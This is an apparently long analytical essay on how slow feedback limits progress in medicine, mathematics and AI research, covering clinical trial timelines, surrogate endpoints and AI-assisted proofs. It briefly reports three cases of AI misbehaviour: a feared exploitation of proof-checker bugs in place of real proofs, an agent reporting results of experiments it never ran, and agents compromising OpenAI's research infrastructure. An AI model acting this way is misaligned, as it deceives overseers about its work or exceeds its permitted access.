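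Selection over long periods is the hardest route for AI developers to copy. They can compare many versions of a model on short tasks within hours, but they have to wait five years to see which version chose the best five-year strategy. A thousand copies of one model would also give them much less to choose between than a thousand managers, because the copies would tend to make the same mistakes.

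## How long do experimental science and medicine wait for an answer?

Turnaround times in experimental science range from minutes to decades. Scientists have to wait for the physical world, much as managers wait for the market. Cells take time to grow, a field of wheat gives one harvest a year, and some questions in physics need a machine that nobody has built yet.

The clinical figures in the table are medians from *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* (Wong, Siah and Lo, 2018), which uses trial records for more than 21,000 compounds from 2000 to 2015. The other rows use textbook values, an OECD testing guideline, European seed rules and the history of CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva.

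| Experiment | Typical wait | What takes the time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical assay | Minutes to hours | The reaction | Textbook value |
| Bacterial culture | Overnight | Growth, with a doubling about every 20 minutes for *E. coli* | Textbook value |
| Human cell culture | Days to weeks | Growth, with a doubling about once a day | Textbook value |
| Test for cancer risk in mice or rats | 18 months to 2 years | Most of the animal's life | OECD |
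| Field trials of a new crop variety | At least 2 years | One harvest a year | European seed rules |
| Phase I clinical trial | 1.6 years | Recruitment and safety checks | Wong and colleagues |
| Phase II clinical trial | 2.9 years | Recruitment and treatment | Wong and colleagues |
| Phase III clinical trial | 3.8 years | Recruitment and treatment | Wong and colleagues |
| Large Hadron Collider | 15 years from approval to first collisions | Construction | CERN |

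An experiment with a long wait can still produce a lot of data. At the Large Hadron Collider, the slow part was getting to the first result. Once the collider was running, bunches of protons could cross 40 million times a second, and physicists found the Higgs boson less than three years after the first collisions.

Researchers can also speed up some biological processes. In 2018 plant scientists reported that long days under lamps produced up to six generations of spring wheat a year, compared with two or three in an ordinary glasshouse. Breeders can use this to develop a new variety faster, but they still need real seasons to find out how it yields in a dry summer.

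### From a target to an approved drug

Drug development is probably the best-documented slow loop in science. It typically takes 10 to 15 years and costs around $2.6 billion, according to *Trained Immunity*, a review of drug research on the immune system. The work goes through seven stages:

1. Researchers choose a target, usually a protein that they think contributes to a disease.
2. Chemists make and test molecules that act on the target, then pick one as the "preclinical candidate". The drug company Insilico Medicine (2026) puts the usual time for this early work at 2.5 to 4 years.
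3. The company tests the candidate's safety in animals and asks a regulator for permission to give it to people.
4. Phase I tests safety in a small group, often of healthy volunteers.
5. Phase II looks for signs that the drug works against a particular disease.
6. Phase III compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in a larger group.
7. A regulator reviews the evidence. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) aims to decide within about a year, or about eight months for priority cases.

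*The clinical trials puzzle* reports an average of 16 years between a protein's discovery and the first clinical trial of a drug that targets it, and another six years until the first approval.

Most drugs that enter trials fail. Wong and colleagues counted each drug-disease pair as a separate programme and calculated how often programmes reached the next stage.

| Type of drug | Phase I to II | Phase II to III | Phase III to approval | Phase I to approval |
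|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66.4% | 58.3% | 59.0% | 13.8% |
| Cancer | 57.6% | 32.7% | 35.5% | 3.4% |
| Heart and circulation | 73.3% | 65.7% | 62.2% | 25.5% |
| Vaccines for infectious diseases | 76.8% | 58.2% | 85.4% | 33.4% |

The three rates in the top row multiply to about 23%, not 13.8%, because the overall rate leaves out programmes that are still in progress, many of which have already passed a phase or two. When Wong and colleagues counted only the transitions they could observe directly, the overall rate fell to 6.9%. Two earlier studies, using other methods, found about 10%. A drug entering Phase I therefore has between a one in fourteen and a one in seven chance of approval.

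Cancer drugs spend the longest in trials and fail the most often. Their median time in trials was 13.1 years, compared with 5.9 to 7.2 years for drugs in other fields. At a success rate of 3.4%, a company that starts ten cancer programmes has a 71% chance of getting no approvals.

Development has not become faster since then. The research firm IQVIA put the time from the start of Phase I to approval at 9.7 years in 2023, 8.9 in 2024 and 10 in 2025, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026).

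### How much of the wait is biology?

For many drugs, waiting to see the effect on a patient takes up surprisingly little of a clinical trial. *Assessment of Clinical Trials Supporting US Food and Drug Administration Approval* (Zhang, Puthumana and colleagues, 2020) examined the main trials behind new approvals. In those for 2015 to 2017, researchers measured the main outcome after a median of 24 weeks, about an eighth of the 3.8 years a typical Phase III trial takes.

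Recruitment takes longer, about a third of a Phase III trial. Applied Clinical Trials reports a median enrolment time of 16.3 months in 2025, up from 14.9 the year before. The remaining half or so of the trial probably goes on preparing hospitals, following the last patients to enrol, monitoring safety and checking the data. These shares are rough because the medians come from different sets of trials.

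Time also passes between trials, while companies decide whether to continue and prepare the next study. These gaps grew by three months in 2025, according to the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026). Regulatory review takes about one year of the ten, though regulators also influence the number and size of a company's trials.

The FDA has asked for fewer trials recently. In *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, Narayan, Irvin and colleagues (2026) found that the average number of trials supporting each approval fell from 3.41 in 2016 to 1.39 in 2024, when 69% of approvals relied on a single trial. Yet total development time in 2025 was as long as at any point in the past decade. Running fewer trials evidently doesn't save much time if each one takes longer to enroll patients and the company waits longer between trials.

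Three trials run one after another, each measuring its outcome after 24 weeks, would need only about a year and a half of waiting for the drug's effects. A drug company could in principle come close to that if it recruited patients instantly and left no gaps between trials. A treatment meant to prevent dementia in twenty years' time could not be tested this quickly. The 24-week figure is as low as it is partly because 59% of the trials from 2015 to 2017 measured a proxy instead of how patients felt, functioned or survived.

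### What a proxy measure saves, and how it can fail

In medicine a proxy measure is called a surrogate endpoint. A diabetes trial may measure average blood sugar after six months instead of counting heart attacks and cases of blindness over the next decade. Some proxies work very well. Doctors can tell within weeks whether an HIV treatment is working by measuring the amount of virus in a patient's blood, and keeping that amount low prevents AIDS.

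The FDA can grant "accelerated approval" to a drug for a serious disease if a proxy is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run another trial to confirm the benefit. *Comparison of Duration of Postapproval vs Pivotal Trials for Therapeutic Agents* covers 32 such approvals between 2009 and 2018. The trials that supported approval lasted a median of 10 months. Since then, 19 of the 32 had become regular approvals. For the other 13, the confirmatory results were still missing or had not been good enough.

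The best-known failure of a proxy involved heart attack survivors, who often have extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers. Survivors with many of these beats are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors reasonably expected drugs that suppressed them to save lives. The *Preliminary report* (1989) from the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial notes that nobody had shown that they did.

The trial recruited patients with at least six extra beats an hour. Patients first tried the drugs and entered the main comparison only if the drugs suppressed their extra beats. Everyone in that comparison had therefore passed the proxy test. The researchers then randomly assigned them to an active drug or a placebo.

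NEJM Journal Watch gives the final result for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. After an average of 10 months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). Disturbances of heart rhythm, which the drugs were meant to prevent, caused two-thirds of the deaths. The researchers continued with a third drug, moricizine, but stopped that trial early as well. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* reports too many cardiac deaths in the first two weeks of treatment and little prospect of a long-term benefit.

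Individual doctors could hardly have noticed the danger. A doctor who treated 20 such patients for 10 months would expect 0.7 deaths without the drugs and 1.7 with them, a difference easily put down to bad luck. By the sample-size rule for comparing two groups, reliably detecting this difference in death rates takes about 380 patients in each group. Meanwhile, the doctor would see the extra beats disappear in patient after patient, which was fast, clear feedback that wrongly suggested that the drugs were helping.

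A simple equation shows what went wrong:

effect on the outcome = *a* × *b* + *c*

Here *a* is how much the drug changes the proxy, *b* is how much changing the proxy changes the outcome, and *c* is everything else the drug does. A trial of the proxy measures only *a*. The extra beats may have been a sign of a damaged heart rather than a cause of death, which would make *b* small. The drugs could also trigger dangerous rhythms, which made *c* harmful.

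This matters a great deal for AI because it can search through far more molecules than a chemist can. Searching for the largest *a* does not keep *c* small, and using a larger sample only makes the estimate of *a* more precise. If a proxy has worked for ten similar drugs, that is some evidence that it will work for an eleventh. It is weaker evidence that the proxy will work for a drug that acts in a completely new way, which is the kind many people hope AI will find.

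### Slow trials also change what people study

Companies avoid questions that take a long time to answer. Budish, Roin and Williams found evidence of this in cancer research, where trials vary widely in length (*Do firms underinvest in long-term research?*, 2015). If most patients with a disease die within a year, researchers soon see whether a drug extends their lives. With an early-stage cancer that most patients survive for a decade, researchers may have to wait much of that decade.

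The wait costs companies money. A patent usually lasts 20 years from the date of filing, and companies tend to file before trials begin, so each extra year of trials leaves one less year to sell the drug without competition. Managers may also care too much about quick returns. Budish and colleagues found fewer privately funded trials for the types and stages of cancer with higher five-year survival rates.

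This pattern could have other causes. Late-stage patients need new drugs more urgently, and their cancers might be easier to study. Budish and colleagues therefore looked at leukaemia and other blood cancers. Regulators have long accepted proxies such as blood counts for these cancers, so drug trials do not have to wait for survival data. Among these cancers, longer survival was not associated with less research. In publicly funded trials, whose sponsors depend less on patents, research still fell as survival rose, but less steeply than in private trials.

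Blood cancers differ from other cancers in many ways, so neither comparison is conclusive, but together they are good evidence that delay itself deters companies. Budish and colleagues estimated that American patients diagnosed in 2003 alone lost about 890,000 years of life because of the missing research. They suggest, among other remedies, using proxies more widely, which would help only where the proxies are sound.

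### How much could AI compress?

The best-known optimistic forecast is *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) by Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic. It predicts that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. As McCarty's *Levers for Biological Progress* describes it, this would include preventing or treating nearly all infectious and inherited diseases and eliminating most cancers.

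This is roughly a tenfold acceleration. Amodei does not expect a hundredfold or thousandfold one, because intelligence is not the only limit on progress in biology. Good data is scarce, physical processes take time, and living things are extremely complicated. Clinical trials add further delays. He argues that a tenfold gain is possible because AI would do the whole job of a biologist, including inventing new methods and directing experiments, and because a small number of such inventions have driven much of the progress in biology.

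Amodei also argues that trials are slow partly because most drugs barely work. The sample-size rule supports this, since an effect twice as large needs only a quarter as many patients, which would cut 16 months of enrolment to four at the same rate of recruitment. The main trial of Pfizer and BioNTech's COVID-19 vaccine, for example, began in July 2020 and had a clear result by November, partly because the vaccine prevented about 95% of cases. The speed also depended on an epidemic that infected participants quickly, tens of thousands of volunteers, and governments willing to pay for everything at once.

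Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* objects that Amodei confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. If AI doubled the share of drugs that work, the same number of trials would produce twice as many medicines, but no trial would finish sooner. This is right for any single drug but less convincing for a disease, because researchers often try a new approach only after the last one has failed. At a success rate of 13.8% they need about seven attempts on average, and at 50% they need two. A higher success rate could therefore bring a cure forward by decades, even if each trial took as long as it does now.

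The number of successive rounds of testing is probably the best way to judge Amodei's forecast. If each idea takes ten years to test in people, scientists get one round of answers in a decade, however many ideas they test side by side. If the wait fell to two years, they would get five rounds, and each could build on the last. For diseases where a drug's effect shows within months, the delays are mostly organisational, and much faster progress looks possible if companies, hospitals and regulators all change how they work. For ageing and prevention, faster progress depends on finding trustworthy proxies, and checking a proxy takes years.

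### Robotic laboratories

AI can already run some experiments with little help. At the A-Lab in Berkeley, robots make and test new materials, and an AI agent interprets each result and proposes the next experiment. Sisson (2026) reports in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* that the lab gets through experiments about 100 times as fast as a human researcher. Working day and night instead of 40 hours a week accounts for a factor of only about four. Because powder takes just as long to bake in a robotic lab, the rest must come from handling many samples at once and deciding quickly what to do next.

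A hundredfold increase in speed is of little use if the test at the end of each loop is unreliable, as the laboratory's work has also shown. In 2023 its team reported making 41 new materials in 17 days. Software had identified the products from X-ray patterns, as a quick substitute for careful analysis by a chemist. Outside researchers doubted that the materials were new and that the data supported the claims, and the journal *Nature* later published a correction.

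Language models have begun to direct biological experiments too. In February 2026 the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks and OpenAI reported that GPT-5 had designed more than 36,000 reaction mixtures for making a protein and cut the cost of production by about 40%. Reshma Shetty, a co-founder of Ginkgo, told Riddle (2026), in *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments*, that the "really wild moment" was seeing a laboratory notebook entry written by the model. The project took only six rounds of experiments. Automation increased the number of experiments in each round far more than it increased the number of rounds.

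### Drugs that AI designed

Rentosertib, one of the most advanced AI-designed drugs, is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule. Getting from target to preclinical candidate took about 18 months, according to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop* gives the usual time as three to five years.

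In the phase 2a trial, 71 patients received a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks. Doctors measured how much air each patient could breathe out after a full breath. On average this rose by 98.4 millilitres at the highest dose and fell by 20.3 on placebo. The gain is above the smallest change that matters to patients, which *TechBio 3.0* puts at about 80 millilitres.

This result is promising but not firm. Each group had only about 18 patients, and by the sample-size rule, a comparison that small can reliably detect only a difference nearly as large as the ordinary spread between patients. The trial's main purpose was to check safety. Lung capacity is also a proxy, and 12 weeks is too short to show whether patients live longer.

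The Phase III trial is designed to treat 320 patients for 52 weeks. If they are split evenly between drug and placebo, the trial can detect a difference about a third the size of the smallest one the earlier trial could detect. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the first patient in September. If enrolment takes a typical amount of time, the last patient would finish around the beginning of 2029, so this trial would take much longer than the whole discovery stage.

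Insilico has saved some time in two ways that didn't require AI. It skipped the usual Phase IIb trial and went straight to Phase III in China, as Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* reports. Its chief executive told GEN, a biotechnology news magazine, that it also ran the Phase IIa trial in China, partly because patients enrol quickly there.

Evidence from other AI-designed drugs is still limited. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that programmes using AI at small drug companies passed Phase I 75% of the time, substantially more often than similar programmes without AI. The AI programmes did no better in Phase II, and too few have reached Phase III to compare. The number of programmes is small, and success rates and speed have not improved across the industry.

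This is roughly what one would expect if AI is better at designing molecules than at understanding disease. Phase I mostly tests whether a molecule is safe, while Phase II tests whether acting on the target helps patients. Most of the programmes used AI to design a drug for a target that was already known. If their success rates in every other phase matched the averages from Wong and colleagues, raising the Phase I success rate from 66% to 75% would produce only about 13% more approved drugs.

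### Simulation instead of experiment

A good enough simulation would remove the wait, as has already happened for one important problem, finding the shape of a protein. This used to take months or years of laboratory work, but since 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has been able to predict many shapes accurately within minutes or hours. However, AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 structures that scientists had worked out by experiment over half a century. It made repeating those slow experiments unnecessary for similar proteins.

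Researchers now want to build "virtual cells", models that predict how a cell will respond to a drug or a change in its genes, but results so far are mixed. A 2025 study in *Nature Methods* tested seven deep-learning models on predicting the effects of altering genes. None beat very simple methods, such as predicting the effect of changing two genes by adding the effects of changing each one. Newer models may well do better. A virtual patient would be much harder to build, because few people have had their cells, organs and health measured in detail over many years.

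### Slow discovery and slow training

Delayed results could limit both the pace of discovery and how well developers can train an AI scientist. The evidence for these two claims is quite different, although people often treat them as one.

The claim about pace is well supported, at least for medicine. Even a perfect AI scientist would have to wait for patients to enrol and for their bodies to respond. This waiting, like any outcome delay, takes almost no computation.

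The claim about training is weaker, because a model can learn from old trials without waiting for new ones. Wong and colleagues had data on about 41,000 industry programmes. Telling a 15% success rate from a 10% one takes about 700 programmes in each group, as it does with start-ups, so the existing record is easily large enough to detect differences of that size. A model can also practise designing controls, reading instruments and spotting contaminated samples on experiments that take a day, and use those skills in a programme that takes ten years.

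The record has serious gaps, though, because it contains only the drugs that companies chose to test. It also has little on preventing disease, for the reasons Budish and colleagues identified. Asimov Press points out that AI needs rich data from people, especially from small early studies, before it can design much better drugs. Slow trials therefore limit training as well as discovery, since each new kind of drug has to reach patients before a model can be trained on how people respond to it. Small, quick human studies would help with both problems.

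Choosing what to study may be the hardest skill to train. An experiment on a newly discovered protein might take a week, but if the first trial comes 16 years later and the first approval 22 years later, a model gets almost no timely feedback on whether the protein was worth studying. Old records can supply some of that feedback, but they are less useful for judging a field that did not exist 22 years ago.

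## What does mathematics show about long problems with quick checking?

Proving a theorem can take longer than developing a drug, but a computer can often check the proof in minutes, whereas a drug trial has to wait for patients to enrol. Mathematics is therefore the clearest case of long projects with fast feedback, and in 2026 AI systems solved some of its most famous problems.

### How a proof checker works

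Mathematicians usually write proofs in ordinary language and leave out steps that an expert can fill in. Other experts then check the proof for mistakes, which can take months. With a proof checker such as Lean, the author writes the proof in a programming language and a computer checks every step.

Suppose someone wants to prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even. The numbers are 2*m* and 2*n*, so the author must supply a whole number *k* for which 2*m* + 2*n* = 2*k*. Lean accepts *k* = *m* + *n* because the equation then follows from a rule of arithmetic already in its library. An author who typed *m* × *n* by mistake would see an error at that line within seconds.

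Lean breaks each proof into elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel checks them against fixed logical rules, so the result doesn't depend on luck or opinion. The kernel might contain a bug, so Lean's developers recommend also running several independently written checkers. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that AI models became good at finding such bugs in 2026, and that some people feared a model might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. Breitner had not seen any model try this unprompted, but wrote a new checker with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem.

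A correct proof is useful only if it proves the intended statement, and people have to judge that for themselves. For the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed, there was very little to read. The hypothesis concerns the points *s* where a certain function, ζ, equals zero. Lean's main mathematical library, Mathlib, expresses it in one line, which amounts to this:

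if ζ(*s*) = 0, and *s* is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of *s* is ½.

Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, released on 20 November 2026, is about 17 million lines long. Nobody could read that in a day, but the people who maintain Lean and its library certified the proof as correct the day after its release (Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Experts had already vetted the one-line statement, and two programs confirmed that the proof established exactly that statement.

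The checking took much less than a day. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that one checker verified the whole proof in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 processor threads, while another took about 28 minutes on 80 threads. The faster one checked about 1.5 million definitions and results, averaging less than a hundredth of a second of processor time each.

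Some proofs take far longer to check. On Mastodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) describes a Lean proof that the hypothesis holds up to a height of 10<sup>8</sup>, which covers only a limited range of the points *s*. The proof relies on so much arithmetic that building it took more than 240,000 processor hours, or about 27 years on a single processor.

### Old problems, short runs

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), whether a smooth flow can break down had been an open question for roughly 90 years. In September OpenAI proved that a flow can "blow up", reaching infinite speed, under a specially designed outside force. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that 10,000 AI agents found the proof under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians.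 A post by the programmer Simon Willison, with the same title as OpenAI's, quotes OpenAI's figures for the run and covers a dispute over credit (Willison, 2026).

The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture concerns functions of limited complexity whose value depends on many on-off switches. According to the conjecture, if the value varies noticeably, then flipping some single switch must make a noticeable difference on average. This implies that a quantum computer cannot answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. Swayne (2026), in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*, traces the conjecture to a 2008 lecture. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, recalls a 2019 proof attempt that turned out to be wrong, and researchers who built whole research programmes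 around the problem. The company Physical Superintelligence (PSI) describes the successful attempt in *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026).

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, proved the hypothesis with the company's model, Claude, and quotes from his account of the work.

| Problem | Open for | How long the AI worked | What people did | Source |
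|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes blowup with an outside force | About 90 years | 88 hours, plus 17 to write and check the proof in Lean | Chose the problems and directed the agents | Willison |
| Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture | 18 years | Complete proof on the third day | Built the research system that ran the model | PSI |
| Riemann hypothesis | 167 years | About six weeks from the first step in Alpöge's timeline | Alpöge guided the approach until Claude took the lead | Mowshowitz |

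The Riemann proof is the weakest evidence of what AI can do alone. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported in August that Claude had tried to prove the hypothesis and failed. The successful attempt had an expert to guide it and started from a new result, which OpenAI published on 6 October. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) says that this result was one of several hundred in a single release, most of which needed only one prompt.

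A problem can also seem harder than it is because it is old. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* reports that Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics, used ChatGPT to solve a problem that leading mathematicians had tried and failed to solve. The solution used a method no person had thought of. Evidently a problem can stay open for decades because one idea is missing, and the time it stays open doesn't show how long that idea takes to work out.

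### How long was the feedback loop?

The Navier–Stokes run took less than four days, but its agents wrote about 130 billion tokens. At roughly three-quarters of a word per token and three or four words per subjective second, that is about 900 subjective years of experience. If a model could learn only from the verdict on a complete proof of this size, its horizon would be far longer than the 32 years at the top of Cotra's range.

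OpenAI almost certainly did not train the model that way. At GPT-6 Astra's public price, which Willison uses to estimate the cost, one such attempt would cost about $6.5 million, and 1,000 practice attempts $6.5 billion. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower, but the model must still have learned most of its skill on much shorter problems. This is some of the best evidence for Cotra's suggestion that what a model learns on short problems may carry over to longer ones.

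Lean may not have supplied much of the feedback during the run either. OpenAI's figures count the Lean work separately, as a step after the agents had reached their solution, so the agents probably relied mainly on their own judgement of one another's arguments. Problems with checkable answers are good for training that judgement, because checking the answer can quickly reveal that a model has accepted a faulty argument.

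Checking individual steps also can't show whether a proof is making progress. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), derives the Riemann hypothesis from thirteen other hypotheses, stated in more familiar terms. A checker could confirm every step of such a derivation without showing whether the thirteen hypotheses can be proved. An author can still check the rest of a proof before the hardest part is ready. In *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), for example, the later stages of Alpöge's argument pass the checker with the difficult estimate as an explicit assumption.

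A model therefore still has to learn which routes are promising, and it can learn this only from how whole attempts turn out. Luck matters here too, so comparing two methods may take 1,400 attempts, the same as the number of ventures needed to compare two start-up strategies. But a failed proof does no harm, and with enough chips, all 1,400 three-day attempts can run in the same three days.

### Choosing what to prove

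No checker can show whether a theorem was worth proving. In the Navier–Stokes case, most specialists had wanted to know whether a fluid can blow up without any outside force. Howlett explains in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the official problem statement, written in 2000, also allowed solutions with a force. The AI used this option, and three mathematicians soon proved that its method could never work without the force. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger solution in November that doesn't use a force.

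The official statement was in effect a proxy for what the specialists cared about. The proof satisfied the statement exactly, and Lean could not have detected the difference between the two. The choice of wording took 26 years to matter this much, so people who write such statements get very slow feedback on them.

AI has done better at finding out which of several possible statements is true. The best possible method for multiplying two large tables of numbers, each with *n* rows and *n* columns, takes roughly *n*<sup>ω</sup> steps, where ω is called the matrix multiplication exponent. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) writes that he had often heard colleagues say they were extremely confident that ω was 2. OpenAI's AI proved in October that ω is at most 9/4, and in November that it is at least 9/4. The answer was a discovery, since these experts had expected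 a different one, but the question dates from the late 1960s.

There is a little evidence that models can also choose questions. When Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis in August, it turned to a related problem and improved a long-standing lower bound on the share of zeros that satisfy the hypothesis. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) quotes Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who saw this as interesting research "as opposed to just solving specific problems that are fed into it". The example is modest because mathematicians had been working to improve that bound for decades, and moving to a nearby question is much easier than inventing one that a field will work on for a century.

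Models and people both seem poor at judging which problems can be solved soon. According to Williams, the mathematician Terence Tao had recently guessed that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Mowshowitz reports that Claude put the chance of success within 40 days at 0.05%. Famous problems are solved so rarely that forecasters get little practice, though one surprise does not prove that such forecasts are unreasonable. An expert can also be right about a method and still be surprised by the result. In August the mathematician James Maynard told TechSpot that he saw "no pathway" from Claude's approaches at the time to the hypothesis itself, and the eventual proof started from a different idea.

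Finding out what a proof is worth can take even longer. Tao said in March that mathematicians prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect a solution to require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant fields. Alpöge's proof is a success by that standard only if other people can use its ideas, and Williams notes that it is still too long and rough for anyone to tell. The same was true of OpenAI's October release. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* the next day that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs. He also quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who found one of them almost unreadable but could imagine a "heavenly" future in which AI would help mathematicians with vision and creative ideas check those ideas and carry them out.

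Developers could use proxies to give a model quicker feedback on the questions it poses. A proof system can reject a conjecture that is false or has a two-line proof, and can measure whether a new definition shortens the proofs already in Mathlib. Experts can rate whether a question looks interesting. None of these would reliably pick out a question like Riemann's, whose importance became clear as later mathematicians built hundreds of papers on it. A model could study that history, but it would learn what mattered in older fields, as an AI scientist would from old drug trials.

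### What carries over to other work

Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's prediction that the methods behind the Riemann proof will generalise to "anything you can definitely test". Williams thinks the methods may not generalise far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. Models could then solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding.

Whoever is right about this, the 2026 proofs are strong evidence that, when a machine can check the result, the time a task takes people is a poor guide to the feedback a model needs to learn it.

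## How long does an experiment take in AI research?

A computer can often score a newly trained AI model in minutes, much as it can check a mathematical proof. But training the model first can take anywhere from five minutes to most of a year, and the score depends partly on luck.

### From an idea to a result

A typical experiment goes through six steps:

1. A researcher picks a change to test, such as a new rule for adjusting a model's parameters.
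2. The researcher writes the code and checks that the run will fit the available chips and time.
3. The job waits in a queue until the chips are free.
4. The training run produces a model.
5. An evaluation scores the model. The score is often the validation loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text that was not in its training data.
6. The researcher works out what the score means, keeps or drops the change, and chooses the next one.

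The eight AI researchers interviewed for Owen's *Automation of AI R&D* (2024) all expected automation over the following five years to focus on coding and debugging rather than on forming hypotheses or analysing results. So far they have been roughly right. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its researchers' use of agents grew for every kind of task between January and August, notably for technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a tiny share of what the agents wrote. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown, so agents may explain only part of the increase.

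Once an agent does the coding, training can take up most of the cycle. SkyPilot, which makes software for running jobs on cloud computers, describes an agent that improves a small language model. The agent spends about 30 seconds editing the code, five minutes training the model, and 30 seconds reading the result and planning the next test.

The benefit of faster coding therefore depends on how long the run takes. Suppose a person needs two and a half hours to write the code and study the result, and an agent needs one minute. With a five-minute run, the agent shortens the cycle from 155 minutes to 6, a factor of about 26. With a run of two and a half hours, the agent only halves the cycle, and with a six-day run it saves less than 2%.

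Training does not always take up most of an experiment's time, even when an agent runs the experiment. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) measured a single agent completing 2.26 trials an hour, or one about every 27 minutes, with a training budget of ten minutes per trial. The rest of the time must have gone on evaluation, queueing, record-keeping and the agent's own work between trials.

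Experiments also take up most of the time when agents carry out a whole research project. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, had three agents write 117 computer science papers, from the first idea to the final text. Claude Code took 13.0 hours a paper, Codex 6.8 and Kimi Code 4.1. All three spent most of that time on experiments and almost none on revising the papers. Kimi Code's speed was partly a sign of poor work, because it often reported results that did not match its own files, including some from experiments it never ran.

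Security problems can also delay experiments. In July, after agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it tightened security.

### From five minutes to nine months

In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) gave one agent about ten weeks to redesign an image-recognition model. For each experiment, the agent read its research log, proposed a single change, recorded its reason and submitted one job. It then stopped until the job had finished, and kept the change only if the result beat the best so far. People wrote the original brief and stepped in a few times, for example to give the agent access to published research.

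The agent submitted about 150 jobs, and about 130 of them ran for at least five minutes. The median run among these took about 2.5 hours, and the longest took six days. If all 130 had taken the median time and run one after another, they would have filled only two of the ten weeks. Longer runs account for some of the other eight weeks, and queues and pauses between phases probably account for much of the remainder.

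The largest experiments are frontier training runs, which produce the most capable models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the length of these runs has grown by a factor of about 1.4 each year since 2020. It also estimates that a run should last no more than about nine months, because a developer would get a better model by starting later with better chips and methods.

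The reasoning behind this limit is simple. Suppose the useful computation a developer can buy grows continuously at a rate *g* per year, but a run keeps the chips and methods it started with. A run that has to finish on a fixed date and lasts *L* years must start *L* years earlier, when each month of computing achieved less. The total it achieves is proportional to

*L* × *e*<sup>−*gL*</sup>,

which is largest when *L* = 1/*g*. Epoch AI assumes that methods improve threefold a year and that chips give 1.35 times as much computation per dollar each year. That makes *g* equal to ln 3 + ln 1.35, or about 1.4, and the best length about 8.6 months, with a 90% range of 6 to 14 months. An earlier calculation, in Epoch AI's *The Longest Training Run*, counted growing budgets instead of better methods and arrived at almost the same answer. At the sixfold rate of algorithmic progress that Ho and colleagues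 estimate, the limit would fall to less than six months.

If the trend since 2020 continues, frontier training runs would reach the 8.6-month limit around May 2027, which implies that they take seven or eight months today. Actual runs may be much shorter, since this figure is extrapolated from only 38 models with estimated training times. Outsiders wait longer than the developer to see results because, according to Epoch AI, weeks or months often pass between the end of training and a model's announcement.

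The table shows how many cycles would fit into a year if each started as soon as the last one ended, day and night.

| Experiment | Time per cycle | Cycles in a year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-minute run on one chip | 6 minutes | 88,000 | SkyPilot |
| Ten-minute run on eight chips | 27 minutes | 20,000 | Ning and colleagues |
| Median run in the image-model project | 2.5 hours | 3,500 | Safdar and Saadeldin |
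| Whole paper by an agent | 4 to 13 hours | 670 to 2,100 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Longest run in the image-model project | 6 days | 60 | Safdar and Saadeldin |
| Frontier run at the economic limit | 8.6 months | 1.4 | Epoch AI |

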